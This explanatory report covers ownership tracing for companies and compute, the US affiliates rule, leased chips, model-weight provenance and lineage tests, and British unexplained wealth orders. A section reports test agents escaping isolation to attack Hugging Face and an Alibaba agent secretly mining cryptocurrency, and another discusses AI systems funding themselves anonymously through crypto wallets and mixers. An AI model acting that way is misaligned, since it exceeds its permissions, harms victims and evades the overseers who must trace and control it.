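Setting up another company costs very little, so a rule that only multiplied ownership shares would be easy to avoid. Most rules therefore test both ownership shares and control. Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, companies must multiply the stakes along each ownership chain and add up the results, and must also look for anyone who has control by other means.

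Control of a company can be hard to see. A founder might own 15 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, while the other 85 shares have one vote each. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64%, with a stake well below the 25% threshold. Someone with no shares may have the right to appoint most of the directors, or may have made a loan so large that the company can't refuse the lender anything. A cousin may hold shares on the real owner's behalf. To find these arrangements, an investigator needs the shareholder agreements, the loan contracts and the bank's record of who can approve payments, and the company may not want to hand them over.

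Sometimes nobody passes either test, as when five unrelated investors own 20% each and decide everything together. Under many rules, the company then names its most senior manager as the beneficial owner, which meets the reporting requirement but gives an investigator almost no information about who benefits.

### Registers of owners

A government register of beneficial owners would save every seller and cloud company from repeating this work. The United States nearly created one with the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021. The Act required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report, and they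 don't have to name American owners.

Hao Global, the dormant Texas company in the Gatekeeper smuggling case, would have nothing to report under the narrower rule. The original version might not have helped much either. It would have named Alan Hao Hsu, but not the buyers in China who were paying for the chips, because customers aren't owners. A chip supplier couldn't have searched the register either, because Congress opened it mainly to government agencies and to banks that had their customer's consent.

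A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their registers of company owners to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck this down as a disproportionate intrusion on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering, and member states had until July 2026 to adopt those provisions. A company can also qualify if it is about to do business with the firm it looks up and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A chip seller worried about export controls would have to argue that this concern overlaps with money laundering.

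Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, has a central register of the people who control companies, but only public agencies can search it.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Britain, which opened its register to the public in 2016, letting outsiders test it. Two years later, the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners with a listed age under two, including one whose date of birth was still in the future. Checking ages this way would miss anyone who falsely entered a plausible adult's name, so the true error rate was probably higher than anyone could measure from the register alone.

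Britain also has a register for foreign companies that own British property. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick reported in 2023 that essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public for 71% of the properties these companies held, often because of trusts.

Britain has since given its registrar more power to reject suspicious entries, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to prove their identity. A real person who passes the identity check could still be holding the shares for someone else. A chip seller should therefore treat a register as a starting point and compare it with the customer's own documents, because a mismatch is often more informative than either source.

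### The affiliates rule

American export controls leave most of the work of tracing owners to the seller. The Entity List, which now includes Megaspeed, has traditionally covered little beyond the companies it names. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name that could buy restricted goods for itself until BIS noticed and listed it too. Even a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was outside the restrictions unless BIS had listed the office or there was information that the goods were for the parent.

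BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies (Federal Register, 2025). BIS borrowed the threshold from the US Treasury's sanctions office, so many exporters already had software for checking it.

BIS illustrates the affiliates rule with four companies. Companies A and B are on the list and own 35% and 15% of Company C. Their stakes add up to 50%, so C comes under the restrictions of whichever owner faces the stricter ones. C owns 50% of Company D, so D comes under the same restrictions, even though A and B together indirectly own only 25% of it. Once listed companies own at least 50% of a company, the rule counts that company's own holdings in full, as if it were listed, rather than multiplying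 the stakes along the chain. The rule would still apply after five links of 50% each, even though the listed company would indirectly own only about 3% of the last company.

The same method can miss much larger stakes. If a listed company owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of a cloud company, its multiplied share of the cloud company is 49%, almost twice what A and B have in D. The rule doesn't apply, because the listed company owns less than 50% of the holding company. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says the test concerns ownership, not control, so the rule wouldn't apply even if the listed company chose the entire board. BIS does treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for more checks, and it asked the public whether to lower the threshold.

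The rules are stricter when an exporter can't establish ownership. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of its customer must find out how much. If it can't, it must obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29. The licence application has to name the listed owners, describe the exporter's search and explain why the search failed. A customer that refuses to disclose its ownership may therefore lose the purchase. Liability is strict, so an exporter that doesn't know about a listed owner is still liable for a violation, though its ignorance can affect the size of the penalty.

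The rule does not cover American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed company. BIS's estimates for the separate parts of the rule add up to about 260 extra licence applications a year, which seems low for a rule that affects exporters in every industry. Many exporters that found a listed owner would probably drop the sale. Most of the cost would come from checking customers that turn out to have no listed owner.

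None of this is currently in force. The affiliates rule had operated for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year. According to National Law Review, the US government agreed to the pause in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earth minerals. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the pause through 10 January 2027, when the two governments' extended trade truce also ends. The suspension includes Red Flag 29. The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again, and National Law Review expects Washington to keep using it as a bargaining tool. An exporter signing a two-year supply contract in December 2026 can't know which ownership test will apply to most of the deliveries.

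The suspension matters less for the most powerful chips, because the chip rules already cover companies with an ultimate parent in China. The affiliates rule would also cover subsidiaries of listed companies based outside China. BIS had to name six companies linked to Megaspeed individually, and the listing would not automatically cover a seventh if Megaspeed set one up in the Philippines.

### When the chips belong to investors

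Tracing a company's owner doesn't always identify who owns the chips in its building. AI developers often lease chips from special-purpose companies, which investors create to hold particular assets. This lets the investors finance the hardware without taking on all the risks of the developer's business.

Apollo, an American investment firm, announced one such arrangement in January 2026. Funds that it manages led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a partnership that was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leasing it to a subsidiary of xAI. Another investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, manages the partnership, and Nvidia is one of the partnership's investors. Under the lease, the subsidiary pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

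The partnership therefore has legal title to the chips, while the Apollo-led financing covers about 65% of the purchase price. Nvidia has a financial interest in chips that it made and sold. xAI has most of an owner's usual duties but doesn't own the equipment. If any of the leased chips are in the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents, two contracts separate Anthropic, which decides what those chips compute, from the partnership that owns them.

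The usual tests for a beneficial owner are unhelpful here. If no investor has 25% of the partnership, nobody qualifies under the share test. Under the control test, the beneficial owners are the people who run Valor Equity Partners. They can presumably decide whether to sell the chips when the lease ends, but they don't choose which models the chips train.

A disclosure duty for compute should name the company that has the right to decide what the chips compute, and whoever controls that company. For the leased chips, this would be xAI, or Anthropic for any that Anthropic rents. Export controls and rules on training both concern that company, and the victim of a cyberattack would want to find it first. The data centre's operator should file the report, because it knows who is using the machines even after their legal ownership changes.

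The record should also list the title-holder and the lenders separately. If xAI stopped paying, the partnership could take back the chips and lease them to someone else, or a lender might force a sale. A court that wanted to seize the chips would need to hear from both the title-holder and the lenders. Much of this information already exists, since American lenders usually file public notices of their claims on a borrower's equipment. But the notices can be vague. For example, a claim on "all equipment" doesn't identify individual chips.

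The reporting duty would also need to set a minimum size and duration for the rentals it covers. Otherwise, an operator would have to file a report whenever a student rented eight chips for an afternoon.

### An owner who did not recognise its own agents

Even a complete record of who uses which chips may not show whose software carried out an action. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a test of hacking ability, and moved to contain them.

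METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its findings on the attack in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI's finding came seven days after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Investigators lacked a link between the activity on Hugging Face's systems and a particular job on OpenAI's. Shell companies and false leases did not cause the delay. OpenAI is one of the best-known users of compute in the world, and any reasonable register would have listed it.

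The best evidence for such a link is usually in the logs of the company running the agents, which record what the agents did and which outside addresses they contacted. A useful rule would require large users of compute to keep these logs and search them within a day or two of a victim publishing technical details of an attack. This would cost less than most of the checks above, but it would depend on honesty, since a company could find a match in its logs and not report it. Investigators would still need the cloud provider's records of which tenant was using an internet address at the time of the attack.

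### AI systems that nobody claims

OpenAI's agents had an owner throughout. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, law professor Fagan (2026) considers what the law should do with an AI system that no one can trace to an owner. Fagan has in mind software that does useful work without oversight, collects payment and pays for its own servers. Its creator might carelessly lose track of it or deliberately hide the connection, or another AI system might have produced it and left no trace of its origin. Fagan worries particularly about tax, because an ownerless program that prepared tax returns but paid no tax itself could undercut the companies that do.

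*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how an autonomous AI system could support itself. It could keep money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires a secret key but no bank account in anyone's name, and use mixing services to obscure where the money came from. Developers can already run agents on decentralised networks, where no single operator could shut them down. Investigators may still be able to trace an owner through exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, since these often have to identify their customers, but an agent could seek out exchanges with lax checks. The issuers of some digital currencies can also freeze funds.

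The real incidents that Marino and Juels report are less extreme. In one, researchers at Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, and they knew the agent was theirs.

If an AI system can be traced to its creator, Fagan would give the creator ownership of it and of any further systems it had made. He relies on accession, the legal doctrine under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. In his main example, a company builds a program that looks for useful gaps between existing patents, and the program starts a business based on what it finds. He argues that the company should own that business too, because it would otherwise have less reason to invest in such programs.

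If no one can trace the system, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it runs. On a server that only one company uses, the system would belong to that company. On a large public cloud, it would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access to it, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Fagan thinks a cloud provider such as Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to develop a program that happens to be on its machines. A race to capture the program would quickly produce an owner who could be taxed and held liable.

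When capturing a system would cost more than the system is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no benefit in making the government the default owner, since the government would still have to capture the system before controlling it.

The proposal's most immediate problem is that the winner of the race would probably have committed a crime. Fagan concedes in a footnote that hacking law and cloud contracts forbid this kind of access and would have to change. Changing them safely would be difficult because a hunter who sees an encrypted program on a cloud server can't tell whether it is ownerless or belongs to a hospital without breaking in.

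Software, unlike an elk, is also easy to copy. An untraceable system might be running as 50 copies, and two people could each decrypt a different one on the same day. Both would have a claim, and the other 48 copies would still be running. Fagan chose decrypted access as the test because it is easy to verify, but access to one copy doesn't give control of the rest.

A creator who hid the system on purpose would have the key, so he would win any race to decrypt it and could come forward as its lawful new owner once it had made enough money. The law could prevent this by making whoever captures a system liable for its past taxes and damage, but then few honest people would want to capture a harmful one. Bounties have a similar flaw, because someone could build untraceable systems to collect the reward for catching them.

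Fagan's rule for private servers could be unfair to victims. If an intruder planted a malicious system on a hospital's server and nobody could trace the intruder, the hospital would become the system's owner. Fagan reasons that the server's owner can switch off the machine, and he suggests that insurance could cover the costs. Being able to switch off the machine is a good reason to require the hospital to do so promptly, but it gives little reason to hold the hospital responsible for what the system did before anyone noticed it.

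If the agents had been open to the first claimant when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a stranger could have claimed some of them before OpenAI recognised them as its own. The law on mislaid property avoids this problem by having someone look after the item while the owner has time to return, but an attack in progress can't be left running for weeks. Containing a system and deciding who owns it should therefore be separate steps. The cloud company could suspend the system at once and preserve the evidence, and a court could settle ownership later.

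Fagan accepts that a cloud company should have control of a malicious system if the company can easily isolate it, which it often can. The company can stop a machine without decrypting the program running on it, and it has a record of which account paid for the machine. This works best for systems that use a lot of compute, since someone owns those chips and expects rent for them. A small system that ran on a few rented chips and paid its bills on time could go unnoticed for much longer.

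## Documenting the origin and possession of model weights

An investigator who recovers the weights of an unclaimed AI system will want to know who trained the model and who had permission to hold the weights. Weight files rarely include reliable records of either, so the developer has to record this information during training and again whenever someone new receives a copy.

### What the record would contain

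No law in force in early December 2026 appears to require a complete provenance record for weights. A useful one would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What it would say | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and ultimate parent | Company registers |
| Base model | The model that training started from, if any | A lineage test, which compares two models |
| Training compute | Total operations, and the cluster used | Cloud invoices and chip-hours |
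| File hash | A code calculated from the file | Recalculating it |
| Authorised holders | Everyone with permission to keep a copy | Contracts and licences |
| Copies | Where the files are, and who can decrypt them | Access logs |

Many developers start from an existing model and train it further, a process called fine-tuning. The record should name that base model because its licence may restrict what they can do with the result.

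The compute entry helps to test the others. By the calculation used earlier for cloud customers, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 100,000 H100s for a month. The same run would take more than four years on 2,000 H100s. A company that has never had more than 2,000 chips but claims to have trained such a model last spring probably got the weights from someone else.

The list of copies is the hardest entry to keep up to date, because a popular service loads its weights into the memory of many machines and the number changes with demand. Listing every temporary copy would be pointless, but a developer could encrypt the stored files, list where it keeps them, and log each time someone obtains a decryption key. This list would be valuable to a thief, so it should probably stay with the developer for inspectors to examine, while a government office kept only the hash and the names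 of the holders.

### What a signature proves

A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight among 70 billion produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

To sign a model, the developer applies a secret key to the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed and that someone with the secret key signed it. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing and verifying AI models.

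A digital signature doesn't prove that the signer obtained the file lawfully. Suppose an employee of a cloud company copies a developer's weights and sells them. The buyer can discard the developer's signature and sign the file with its own key, and the new signature will be valid.

A public log of signatures would help a little, because it would show who signed first. The developer could enter the hash of an unreleased model in March without revealing any weights. If the buyer signed the same file in June, the developer would have good evidence of an earlier claim. But if the buyer changed even one weight before signing, the hashes would not match. Fine-tuning also changes the hash, as does quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A list of stolen models' hashes would therefore detect only unaltered copies.

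The signature also doesn't show how many copies exist, since it is valid for every copy. It is mainly useful between honest parties, such as a developer and a hospital that wants to check that nobody tampered with the model in transit.

### Two federal attempts

Executive Order 14110, which also created the reporting duty for large clusters, required developers of very powerful models to tell the government who owned the weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

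This duty applied to companies that were developing such a model or intended to, so a company that bought or stole a finished one had nothing to report under it. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that, under BIS's 2024 proposal for regular reports, developers would first have notified BIS of models above 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would then have sent them further questions. The proposal lapsed with the order.

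The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export certain weights anywhere in the world. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed that no model met the criteria yet but expected some to soon.

Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS also exempted a private version of an open model, rather than treating it as a new model, if the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose the most powerful open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company could train it further with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and export the result without a licence, but using 5 × 10²⁵ would bring it under the control. Applying this test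 would have required the base-model and compute entries in the table above.

The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on American-controlled chips abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that fine-tuning or quantising the weights would not have removed them from this control. A cloud provider that helped train a covered model for a company from outside a list of trusted countries was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights.

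Companies from the trusted countries could have received weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. Lawful possession would have depended on the building where the weights were kept, which is about as close as any American rule has come to regulating weights like physical hardware.

None of it took practical effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule deleted both the control on weights and its extension to foreign-made weights.

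Between those dates the Commerce Department tried to control access to two models without a general rule on weights. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, partly because it departed from BIS's earlier advice on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

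An order like this can take effect within hours because the developer controls access to its own service, but it doesn't affect anyone who already has the weight files.

### Model registries and New York's registration

A model registry is a government database of powerful models and the companies responsible for them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers confidentially disclose each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The weights would stay with the developer. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

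*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar scheme in more detail. Developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year, and the government could fine them a percentage of their turnover for failing to comply. The paper's summary lists eleven kinds of information, including training compute, the origin of the training data and the security measures for key components, but not a file hash or a record of who has copies.

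Both proposals were designed to tell governments what developers are building, and they would do that fairly well, but they would be less useful for tracing a file of model weights. Registration before release leaves out models that a developer uses only internally, which may be the ones a thief most wants. Without a hash, a dishonest company could point to the registration of one model while running another. Even a hash would help only someone who has the file, and customers who use the model over the internet don't have it.

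New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, if they develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state, and the online portal is already open, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's similar law, SB 53, has no registration programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

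The New York registration does require developers to disclose their owners. Under the relevant section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. This is much stricter than the usual 25% test. A publicly traded developer must list only those who own at least 50%, and many such companies will have no one to list. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta but owns far less than half of its shares, and the section doesn't specify whether votes alone would count.

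The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owner. But the statement need not include where the weights are, who else may hold them, or any means of recognising the file. The requirement also applies only to companies that trained a model of this size, so someone who acquired finished weights would not have to file a statement. The executive order had the same gap.

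The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, though the state's attorney general can seek larger sums for some failures.

The Act's other provisions on weights are also fairly weak. Large developers must publish an account of how they protect unreleased weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the part of the definition that covers stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or injury. The state might therefore not learn of a theft that hurt nobody, even though it might learn that a company had sold a model.

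### Testing origin when the papers are missing

If the record of a model's origin is missing or not trusted, an investigator can compare the model with the one it may have come from. Researchers have developed tests for this that use either the weights or the model's outputs.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that the order of the computing units within a model's layers is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of these small units, and swapping two of them along with their connections does not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models trained separately from different random starting weights, but a fine-tuned model usually keeps the positions of the model it was made from.

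The test measures how well the units of two models match, position by position. It then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the match again after each shuffle. The result is a probability:

p = (1 + shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (1 + all shuffled copies)

If the investigator makes 999 shuffled copies and none matches as well as the original, p is 1/1,000. Separately trained models would produce this result only about once in a thousand comparisons. The investigator can therefore set the rate of false accusations in advance, which is useful in court.

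Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and found every related pair, including models that had gone through long further training. A thief who knew about the test could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so the researchers built another that matches units by how they respond to the same text, regardless of their position in the layer. The second version gives no exact probability, but in their experiments it separated related from unrelated models just as reliably. It also worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

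Comparing two models' weights requires both weight files, and the holder of a suspected derivative may refuse to provide its file. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' outputs. The test gives the suspected derivative and its suspected parent the same prompts and counts how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. It then does the same for the suspected parent and a group of unrelated models. If the suspected derivative matches the parent significantly more often than the unrelated models do, the test reports that one model derives from the other.

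In a trial on more than 600 models, 5% to 10% of those the test flagged as derived were not, and it missed 10% to 20% of the models that were derived.

These error rates are tolerable for deciding whom to question but too high for taking someone's property. Suppose that half the models in a trial were derived, and that the test flagged 80% of them, but 10% of all the models it flagged were not derived. That means it wrongly flagged about 9% of the unrelated models. If a regulator used the test to screen 1,000 models of which only 10 were derived, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 88.

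*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get much stronger evidence from a model's responses. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from the beginning. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, an independently trained model's memory should not follow the same order. The test checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts. On more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, the odds of getting such a result by chance were around one in a hundred million or less in all but six cases.

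| Test | What the investigator needs | Models tested | Errors | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | Found every related pair; the investigator sets the false-match rate | Still worked after long fine-tuning |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Over 600, up to 4 billion weights each | 5–10% of accusations wrong; 10–20% of derived models missed | Heavier training should weaken it, since it changes the answers |
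| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Text probabilities from the suspect, and the original training order | Over 40 fine-tuned models, up to 12 billion weights each | Very strong evidence in all but six cases | All the suspects had had further training |

The provenance record should include the order of the training data, because only the original developer is likely to have it. The developer could log a hash of the order when training begins, so that no one could credibly claim later that the developer invented it to fit a suspect model.

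A model's weights are better evidence of its origin than its answers are, because fine-tuning is meant to change the answers but usually changes each weight only slightly. A regulator could test models' answers to decide which companies to question, then demand the weights from those companies. None of these studies shows how the tests would perform on the largest current models, whose developers keep the weights secret, or against a well-funded thief who had spent months disguising stolen weights.

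### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model by its rival Alibaba. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on its own chips. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, and the group said this was far higher than for other pairs of models. The group also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's published code.

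Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had trained Pangu from another company's model. It said it had used some open-source code and followed the licences.

The correlation was a good reason to investigate but not proof. It was calculated from only a few dozen numbers per model, which summarize billions of weights, and models with similar designs might produce similar patterns. To know how often that happens, the group would have needed to measure many unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues' test avoids this problem because the shuffled copies provide the comparison. The copyright notice was even weaker evidence, since developers often reuse published code with weights they trained themselves.

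Huawei could have answered the accusation more convincingly with records from the training run. A model trained from scratch passes through thousands of intermediate versions, beginning with random weights. Under Shavit's chip-tracking proposal, chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights they were training, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to check that one version led to the next. Faking a whole history would be very hard if someone else already held the hashes. Records produced after an accusation would be less convincing than records logged from the start. No independent finding on Pangu is publicly known.

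### Theft, permitted copying and imitation

Even if Huawei did derive its model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, as alleged, it would not have stolen anything, because Alibaba had released Qwen under a licence that lets anyone modify it if they keep the required notices. A lineage test can show that two models are related, but not whether the relationship was lawful.

| How the holder got the model | Would a test on weights find a link? | What decides whether it was lawful | Where the best evidence is |
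|---|---|---|---|
| Copied without permission | Yes | Whether the holder was authorised | The owner's access logs and list of holders |
| Fine-tuned from an open model | Yes | The open model's licence | The licence and the base-model entry |
| Trained on another model's answers | Usually not | The service's terms, and possibly trade-secret law | The service's customer and usage logs |

A single file can involve more than one of these. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral soon confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it, and that Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had started from an open model, but the person who posted Miqu had no permission to do so. A test comparing Miqu with Llama 2 would correctly show that the two are related, but not that Miqu was leaked.

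Mistral had also put a watermark, a hidden identifier, in the leaked version. If a developer gives each authorised holder a copy with a different watermark, it can tell whose copy leaked, but only if it has kept a list of who received which one.

Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. Tests on weights generally cannot detect it, because the answers carry no information about the order of the units inside the original model. The evidence is more likely to be in the original developer's records. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It had traced the activity to them through account and traffic data, the kind of information that customer checks produce.

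According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version of the act that the governor signed in December 2025 also applied to models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The definition that takes effect in January 2027 omits this provision and counts only training operations toward its threshold. Distilled models can be very capable for their size, so some capable ones are likely to fall below the threshold.

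### Why seizing one copy isn't enough

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. The holder could therefore send out three complete copies in the hour before police seized the drive, and searching the drive might not reveal where they had gone.

In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where people who download a file also pass it on to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but by then it could not find out who had the model.

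A court can order a person to delete every copy of a model's weights and swear to having done so. American regulators have used a similar remedy against companies that trained models on data they shouldn't have had. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. Such an order is much weaker against someone who can keep an encrypted copy abroad than against a company with offices, auditors and employees who might report a violation.

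Limiting the holder's access to chips would help only in some cases. Two H100s have enough memory for the 140-gigabyte model, and a one-terabyte model would need about 13. Both quantities are far below the threshold of every register and customer check described so far, apart from the small-purchase exemption in the CNAS proposal. A thief could run the model for private use on a couple of servers, but serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips and make the thief much easier to find.

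## How unexplained wealth orders and forfeiture without conviction work

Holding an expensive asset without papers is not necessarily illegal, and an investigator who suspects a crime may be unable to prove one. Many countries have legal tools for this situation. An unexplained wealth order (UWO) requires a person to explain how they obtained an asset, while civil forfeiture lets the state take property linked to unlawful conduct without first convicting its owner. Britain uses the two together, mostly against houses and bank accounts, so its statute and cases are the best examples of how they interact.

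### What a British order demands

Parliament added UWOs to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* in 2017, and they took effect in England and Wales in January 2018. Five authorities can apply to the High Court for one: the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime; the tax authority; the Financial Conduct Authority; the Serious Fraud Office (SFO); and the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS).

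The application describes the property and names the person or company that the authority thinks holds it, who can be abroad. The judge must be satisfied of four things:

- There is reasonable cause to believe that the respondent holds the property.
- There is reasonable cause to believe that it is worth more than £50,000 in total.
- There are reasonable grounds to suspect that the respondent's known lawful income was too small to obtain it, or that it came from unlawful conduct.
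- The respondent is a "politically exposed person", or there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the respondent or someone connected with them has been involved in serious crime.

A politically exposed person is someone who holds or has held a prominent public position outside the UK and the European Economic Area, or a relative or close associate of such a person. An order against a British minister would therefore need the link to serious crime.

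For the income test, the court assumes that the respondent paid the market price and allows for any mortgage they could plausibly have had. Suppose a man bought a £4 million house and could have borrowed £1.5 million, leaving £2.5 million to find. If the authority can trace only ten years of earnings at £90,000 a year, those total £900,000 before tax and living costs, so at least £1.6 million is unexplained. "Known" income only includes sources that the authority could reasonably discover, so the test can be met even if the money came from an honest private source, such as an inheritance abroad.

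The link to serious crime is harder to establish when the suspected crime happened abroad. Price and Jenkins, lawyers at Burges Salmon, describe a 2026 High Court decision on overseas money laundering, *National Crime Agency v GKC*. The conduct that produced the money must be a crime both in the foreign country and in England and Wales. However, the authority only needs reasonable grounds to suspect that some of the conduct meets this test, and online scams clearly did.

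Under the Act, a person "holds" property if they have effective control over it, directly or indirectly, even if it is owned through a company or trust. Trustees and even potential beneficiaries of a trust also count as holding its property. An authority that suspects someone of controlling a house through three companies can therefore name that person as the respondent.

Parliament strengthened the power in 2022. If the respondent is a company, the order can now also name a "responsible officer", such as a director, a partner or anyone whose instructions the board usually follows. Authorities can rely on suspicion of unlawful conduct instead of the income test, which helps when a respondent's income is large or impossible to estimate. They also have more time to study replies and are protected from most legal costs if they lose.

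The respondent must state what interest they have in the property, how they obtained it and how they paid for it. The order can also require them to produce documents and give details of a trust. It overrides duties of confidentiality, but not the privilege that protects legal advice. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement in reply can go to prison for up to two years.

An owner who learned of the application in advance could sell the property, so the authority can apply without telling the owner and can ask for an interim freezing order at the same time. Once the respondent replies, the authority has 60 days to decide what to do next. The court can extend this by up to 63 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 days:

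60 + 63 + 63 = 186

The count starts on the day of the reply. If the court allows three months to reply, as it did in both orders the CPS has obtained, the freeze can last about nine months before the authority has to take a further step against the property.

### Silence, a reply and the separate case

A UWO doesn't transfer property. To take the property, the authority normally brings a separate High Court case, called civil recovery, in which it must prove that the property came from unlawful conduct or replaced property that did. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

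Unexplained wealth alone isn't enough for forfeiture without conviction. In 2005 the High Court held, in a case against a man named Green, that the state had to show what kind of unlawful conduct had produced the property, and couldn't win by showing only that he had no known lawful income to pay for his lifestyle.

If the respondent fails to comply with a UWO without a reasonable excuse, the court in the civil recovery case must presume that the state can recover the property, unless someone proves otherwise. The Home Office's *Unexplained wealth orders annual report* (2026), a data annex to the government's yearly count, confirms that this presumption is rebuttable. The presumption covers only the respondent's own interest in the property, and only if that interest is worth more than £50,000.

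The presumption first arose in 2023, more than five years after the orders became available. Yaqub Younis, a Birmingham man on the run after a recall to prison, and his company did not comply with an order. His son asked to become the respondent instead and to have another six weeks, but the judge refused. According to the National Crime Agency's *Failure to respond to Unexplained Wealth Order sets legal history* (2023), the judge froze 14 properties worth £1.25 million for another nine months while the investigation continued. The agency still had to bring its civil recovery case.

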